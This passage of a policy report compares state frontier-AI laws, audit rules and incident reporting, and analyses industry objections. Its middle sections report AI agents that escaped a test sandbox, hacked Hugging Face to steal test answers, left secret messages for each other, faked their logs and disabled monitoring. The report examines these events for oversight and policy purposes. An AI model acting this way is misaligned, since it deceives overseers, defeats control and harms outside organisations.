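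New York left out an important part of SB 53, its protection for employees who report dangers. The New York State Senate's first draft, from March 2025, protected employees as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It also required a yearly independent audit. Legislators removed both provisions before the vote in June.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that New York and California had each dropped from their bills. The state Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), and the House followed within days. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and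 colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, and large developers must also file disclosure statements. The duties to have a framework and an audit start on 1 January 2028. Damage counts as catastrophic above $1 billion, the same threshold as in California and New York. Press accounts differ on the start date and the threshold, so both are taken here from the Act itself.

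The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. The auditor doesn't need a licence or the state's approval.

The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements. The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with that section, which includes following its own framework. If a company promised that outside biologists would test each new model, the auditor can ask for the contracts and the results. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The rules on incident reports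 and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit covers them only as far as the framework does.

The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for files on weapons tests, but applying them to everything could make a thorough audit very slow.

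The company must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. The report must explain any significant departures from the requirements, recommend improvements, describe the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the company may make the same kinds of redactions then too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, but nothing in the Act requires a company to provide one. New York's first draft would have given its attorney general the full report.

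The attorney general can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a bad audit report could lead to a penalty even though it is not a violation in itself. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skipping the audit carries the same penalty. A company that expects an embarrassing report could in principle skip the audit and pay the fine, but it would have to explain publicly why it had no audit.

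Illinois also lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least as strict. California's SB 53 lets federal rules replace only its incident reports.

### The three laws compared

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. This is fair for the duties to publish a framework and report on new models, since the same companies can use nearly the same documents in all three states. The laws differ more in how the state learns of problems and checks what companies tell it.

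| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework, for large developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report, for all frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
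| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes, for safety staff; other employees under an amended general law |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
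| Regulator can add reporting duties | No | Yes | No general power |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### California's rules for auditors

California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

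SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status and procedures for withdrawing it. The criteria must cover technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage such an organization to develop or operate an AI system. If someone sues over harm caused by a system, a passed audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

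An earlier version of the bill would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that did substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, power grids and every other field that uses AI. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels. It relies instead on the agency and on working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

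AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is stricter on auditors. The state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not have interests that would impair its independence, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, but that rule was dropped, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends. The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions.

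California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, and the registry may open a year later. So firms that no state has vetted will probably do the first audits in Illinois.

### Can an auditor judge AI safety?

Industry groups aimed much of their criticism of SB 315 at its audit requirement. At a committee hearing on 20 May, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet said that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called compliance impossible because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* warned that companies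 could break the law simply because too few qualified auditors existed. In June, another trade group, CCIA, asked Pritzker to veto the bill (*Veto Request Illinois SB 315*, 2026).

Under the Illinois law, auditors mainly check whether a company did what it said it would do, and they can establish most of that from the company's records. TechNet's objection would be very strong if the law instead required auditors to certify that a model is safe, because two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

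The auditor still has to judge what "substantially complied" means and whether internal controls work. If a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor must either decide what is appropriate or report that the promise is too vague to check. Reporting that would be useful to the public and might push companies to write more precise frameworks. Financial auditors make comparable judgements about a company's controls, but they have detailed standards and professional licensing to help them. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the trade groups are right that no such standards exist yet for the safety of frontier models.

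The shortage of auditors is a weaker objection. The law covers only a handful of companies, so a few competent teams could do all the work. Illinois also gave them almost 18 months to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to undergo the audits, supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Their support suggests that they thought compliance was possible.

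However, having so few clients could make auditors less independent. An auditor that earns most of its income from two or three developers has a strong reason to keep them happy, even if it owns no shares in them and its fee doesn't depend on the result. Experience with New York City's hiring law shows that published audits can be poor when nobody checks them. California's registry could reduce this risk by giving auditors a registration they could lose.

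TechNet also opposed SB 813. It argued that a California definition of good practice would add to a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar ones, and it preferred national and international standards. Common standards would be better, but federal proposals to license auditors are not yet law. Until they are, rejecting both the audits and the state's attempt to set criteria for auditors leaves companies to check themselves, which Bauer-Kahan compared to letting the industry "grade its own homework".

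A bigger problem with the Illinois audit is its narrow scope. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that it checks whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass every year. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a more demanding review, in which outside evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models, form their own view of the risks and publish any disagreement with the company. Such a review would require the subjective judgements TechNet warned about, but it would also test whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which an Illinois auditor does not have to decide.

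## Have the frontier laws worked so far?

Only California's SB 53 has been tested in practice, since the New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027. It turned large developers' safety frameworks into legal duties, but outsiders can see little about how well the companies follow them. When AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company in July 2026, state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under much older laws.

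### Who is complying?

Most of the companies legislators had in mind, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic added a separate framework for the new law in December 2025. The public can learn from these documents what a company has promised, but not whether it keeps its promises.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, Mission Local reports. Much of this uncertainty comes from the law's design. Reports to the state are confidential, the first yearly summary of them is not due until January 2027, and the law does not require audits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has had no incidents or has concealed them.

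Outside reviews measure how ambitious the companies' safety commitments are, not whether the companies comply with the law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

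The best-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026 from The Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case such a model deceived its developers or worked against them, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it did not believe this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

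No penalty is publicly known to have followed. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but no one is assigned to interpret unclear passages, so the company's reading stands unless the attorney general challenges it in court. An auditor like those Illinois will require from 2028 would at least have to take a position on what such a passage means.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

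In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says it found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident later that month. They ruled out three quickly, because each requires actual harm:

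- **Theft of or tampering with model weights** counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** did not occur, because the damage was far too small. The agents did behave in two of the ways the law's definition lists, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control.
- **Loss of control** also counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but they hurt nobody.

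The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had doubts about all three of its conditions.

The first is deception. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log seems to have no purpose except to mislead whoever reads it.

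The deception must also happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude OpenAI's safety test. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether its models would deceive the company or attack a real business.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds to the harm it could do, and a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered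 the public*. That description would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the attack revealed nothing new about the danger.

So there was a respectable case for a duty to report, but the state did not make it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings on the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident was very unusual in involving hundreds of AI agents that had escaped from their developer.

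Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after a company knows that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has grown, although reports are meant to help the government find out such things. Even a valid report could have been so brief that it gave the state less information than OpenAI published voluntarily on 21 July. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, and a similar attack next year would raise the same doubts there.

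Some of OpenAI's other incidents may fit SB 53 better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so secretly and during ordinary work, that would meet two of the three conditions, leaving only the question of catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state.

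### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. In July he had still called SB 53 strong. By September, while campaigning for Congress, he was saying that those who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong.

Whether he is right depends on which part of the bill he means. The attack was not a "critical harm" as SB 1047 defined it, because it caused neither mass casualties nor $500 million in damage. But the bill set a lower threshold for penalties, which applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, so the state might have sought a penalty if it could show that OpenAI had broken one of the bill's rules.

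Even if no harm occurred, developers had to report incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or their controls failed critically, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The agents' escape fits both descriptions.

| Reporting rule | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Not necessary | Necessary in three of the four categories |
| Deception of the developer | Not necessary | Necessary in the remaining category |
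| Incidents during tests | Included | Excluded from that category if the test was designed to provoke the deception |
| Link to a catastrophe | The incident demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | In that category, the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |

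Wiener is therefore probably right about reporting, but OpenAI could have argued under either law that the link to a catastrophe was too remote. A 72-hour deadline would have informed the attorney general a few days earlier at most, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI explained its part five days later.

SB 1047 could have mattered more for earlier incidents. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and entered an Australian government health database in June, but the public did not learn of either until September. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If it had reported this, the state could have asked questions before the attack on Hugging Face. But SB 1047 would have required a report only if OpenAI had recognised the activity as an incident that raised the risk of a critical harm, and the company seems to have understood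 little of what its agents were doing.

Whether the bill would have prevented the attack is more speculative. It banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but made an exception for testing, which is what OpenAI was doing. It also required companies to be able to shut a model down, but that does not help a company that has not noticed anything wrong. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points instead to the bill's mandatory audits and its duty to take precautions. An auditor who visits once a year would probably not have caught the agents, but could have checked whether OpenAI monitored its tests as closely as it had promised.

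In the voluntary investigation, by contrast, METR and Redwood had to confine themselves to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report therefore contains a good deal about the agents but little about OpenAI's own mistakes.

Newsom's office rejected the criticism of the veto. His spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that the question ignored SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Newsom signed. She said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 answers the charge that Newsom did nothing, but its yearly review would not close the gap that the attack exposed, because the review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the incident categories.

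### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

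OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" means that nobody would have to be hurt first. For this kind of attack, the definition is much better than SB 53's categories. But it would not cover an agent that takes over its developer's own systems, because the developer is not a third party, and it might not cover an agent that vandalises a public website without touching confidential data. Arnold and Llerena's wider proposals would make theft of a model or loss of control reportable without any harm, along with unexpected signs of dangerous abilities or failed security. They also want to give the state power to refine the categories and investigate.

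The request fits what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Calvin thought this sounded like ordinary federalism, and found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier conduct. But he welcomed the substance, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

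A more serious objection is that stricter rules would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff, technology and internal reviews (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that large firms can absorb the costs of regulation but young companies often cannot.

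How much this matters depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If they applied only to large frontier developers, as SB 53's framework duties do, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. If they applied to every frontier developer, Kimura's concern would be fair, though a small company's agents can break into other people's computers just as easily as a large one's. Kimura accepts that the rules could both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

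### What California has changed

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's incident rules appear unchanged. The AI laws that Newsom signed in September dealt with other matters. Besides the two laws on auditors, they include a requirement that chatbot operators assess risks before launch and limits on how employers use AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

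Newsom also issued an executive order that month requiring the state to consult experts on improving its oversight of the industry, but the order puts no new duty on developers. He similarly responded to the SB 1047 debate by convening an expert group, whose report led to SB 53, but that process took a year and he leaves office in January. On 30 September he said the state had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" and left open the possibility of calling a special legislative session.

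Attorney General Rob Bonta was able to investigate the attack without a new law. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, at the end of September. His office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

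### Why the attorney general sued under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He accuses the company of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that its tests were secure. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law but not SB 53, and neither of the suit's two claims rests on SB 53 alone.

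SB 53 could still matter in the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If one of those policies was part of its published framework, breaking it would violate SB 53.

Still, the older laws suit this case better. State officials had said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, so suing the company for not reporting it would be awkward. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can also challenge misleading statements about ordinary security, without having to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

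A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a river. Bonta argues that unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance because escaped agents can attack any system connected to the internet. In a nuisance case, the court weighs the harm against the social value of the activity, with no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state says that the harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

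The remedies differ even more. SB 53 provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a court order to change how a company works would be more useful to the state. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask for such an order and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is seeking penalties of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 times OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The sum could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

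OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta made them sound comparable by calling the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of the others were serious. Besides the Australian case, Bonta describes a swarm of agents that gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

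The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. The known attacks hit a limited number of organisations, so the state has to rely heavily on what future agents might do, and OpenAI can reply that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, and its outcome depends on what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring and what its staff knew at the time.

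### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, improved its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. It also denies stonewalling the investigation. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

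Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI doing so. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies on 12 November list further cases in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, because only the attorney general can seek penalties for a breach of SB 53's safety duties.

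But an industry-wide danger is a reason to regulate the whole industry, and does not excuse any one company. What Anthropic or Meta did also has no bearing on the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions by promising constant oversight and not providing it.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI may have given several briefings and still withheld most of the documents Bonta asked for. SB 53 does little to resolve this, because it gives the state no right to inspect a developer or demand its full records of an incident.

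Other authorities have turned to general laws. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all material on the attack and warned that the company might have broken consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but such investigations can take years.

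Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He said the state could also get a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that the public may never see that account if the case settles before trial.

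## Who opposed these laws, and do their arguments hold?

Technology trade groups and investors have led the opposition to AI laws in the United States. Their arguments about cost have some merit against broad laws such as Colorado's, which would have put duties on thousands of ordinary businesses, but much less against laws that cover a handful of AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually supported Illinois's SB 315, the strictest of the state frontier laws. By then, these laws were milder than the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, and the companies had also changed their positions.

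### The two camps

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, has been involved in most of these disputes. It asked Illinois's governor to veto SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it also asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, but both governors signed the bills. TechNet, NetChoice and several chambers of commerce have made similar arguments, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047.

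Some free-market groups object on principle. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), several of them asked Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it developed a national framework. Outside the United States, the companies that had to comply did much of the lobbying. European manufacturers asked for a two-year pause to the EU Act, and South Korean start-ups wanted more time.

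The supporters are a looser alliance. EPIC, consumer groups and trade unions care most about discrimination and privacy, while Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton focus on catastrophic risk. Anthropic has supported several of the frontier laws. Some Republicans are also supporters, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his bill earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

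### Do state laws form a costly patchwork?

Opponents of state AI laws often start by citing the number of bills. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) lists 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group expects each state to add two or three laws a year, and expects each of those laws to conflict with at least one other state's.

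But many laws can coexist. Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both, and most differences between the frontier laws still allow it to comply with each. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in California, New York and Illinois. In Mondaq (2026), lawyers advise companies to build one compliance programme for all three states.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed out at a debate in December 2026 that some online safety laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. This is a fair complaint, but it concerns children's use of the internet more than AI safety. He also worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would withdraw from states where compliance was too hard.

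The patchwork is more of a burden for employers. A supermarket chain that screens applicants with software must publish a bias audit in New York City and is liable for discriminatory effects in Illinois. From 2027 it must also offer human review in Colorado and notify applicants in Connecticut. It can obey all these laws at once, but it must track them and either run different procedures in each place or adopt the strictest version everywhere.

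Butler, who runs EPIC, replies in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply. This is right about the large developers, but compliance may still be expensive.

### Where the $600 billion comes from

CCIA says that blocking state AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. The figure has two parts.

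The smaller part, $39 billion, is savings on government purchasing. The federal government will spend about $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over the decade. CCIA takes its own finding that AI tools make workers 15% more productive and assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use at these firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on that spending. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%, and it also assumes that contractors would pass on the whole saving in lower prices.

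The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that generative AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. That would add about $660 billion that year. The federal government collects about 17.3% of output in taxes, so it would gain $114 billion in 2035 and smaller amounts in the years before.

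In its table, CCIA compares a baseline economy to one "With Federal Preemption" and attributes the entire 1.5% gain to preemption. That is right only if state laws would otherwise wipe out all of generative AI's contribution to growth until 2035. Penn Wharton did not forecast the effect of preemption. If state laws held back a tenth of that growth, which would still be a lot, preemption would add $56 billion in revenue.

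CCIA's estimate of the gains from removing state laws is higher than Penn Wharton's own estimate for generative AI as a whole. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers thought that generative AI might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, but warned that it was too early to project its effect on the budget.

The group had published a much lower figure six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025):

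| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI tools | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI use from uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on government purchasing | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled mainly because the annual gain in output was fixed at $120 billion in the first version but grew over time in the second. A growing gain is more realistic, but both versions count all of AI's benefits as benefits of preemption.

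### What would compliance cost?

The best independent cost estimates are for California's privacy rules, which resemble Colorado's 2024 law. The rules require businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data and to let people opt out of some automated decisions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports the official estimates. At the wages they assumed, economists working for the state expected a business to need 120 hours ($6,768) for its first risk assessment and up to 360 hours ($32,810) of programming for the rules on automated decisions.

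The two rules would cost the affected businesses about $1 billion in total in the first year and $156 million to $312 million in each later year, or $2.4 billion to $3.9 billion over ten years. Rinehart gives ten-year totals of $22 billion to $35 billion, but these are about ten times what the yearly figures he quotes add up to, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. His argument that the official estimates are too low is stronger. The estimates assume that many businesses will be exempt and that the rest will do the work themselves, but small firms may have to hire consultants at much higher rates.

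California accounts for about a seventh of the US economy. If every state had rules like these, the official figures would imply a national cost of $17 billion to $27 billion over ten years, less than 1% of the $3.2 trillion in output that CCIA says is at stake. The main harm may come from companies delaying or avoiding AI rather than from paperwork, as CCIA could argue, but CCIA has not measured the delay.

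Frontier laws impose costs on far fewer companies. Under President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce all called this estimate much too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 per company a year. Even that is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Frameworks and audits would add to this cost.

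All such estimates are unreliable. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. To argue against state laws, the US Chamber's Crenshaw uses a forecast by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the state's 2024 law would reduce employment by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion. That forecast calls for the same caution, and nobody can check it against actual results because the law never applied.

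### Does regulation help China?

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, asked the White House for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" and warned that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with them, according to Fortune (2025). Americans for Prosperity similarly called the growing number of state rules a threat to national security.

The argument about competition with China is most convincing against a law that can delay a release. Under SB 1047, an American developer might have had to hold back a model while a Chinese rival released a similar one. But SB 53 and its successors cannot delay a release, and the duties they impose need not slow research much. These laws also apply to Chinese developers whose models are available in the states that passed them, although fines would be harder to collect from those developers. China itself requires security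 assessments for some public AI services.

The laws may even help against China, because they require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A stolen model would help a foreign rival far more than a few hundred hours of paperwork for American developers would.

The federal government has also been less cautious about China when it comes to chip exports. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip, the H200. Still, access to that many chips would matter much more to Chinese developers than whether OpenAI has to publish a transparency report.

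### Is a required report forced speech?

xAI has argued that Colorado's law and California's AB 2013 violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, such as its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI also says that these details are trade secrets.

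A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the information it covers helps customers choose between xAI's model and a competitor's. Courts give the state more latitude to regulate such speech. But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could still win, according to the legal research group LawAI. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision before the end of 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply.

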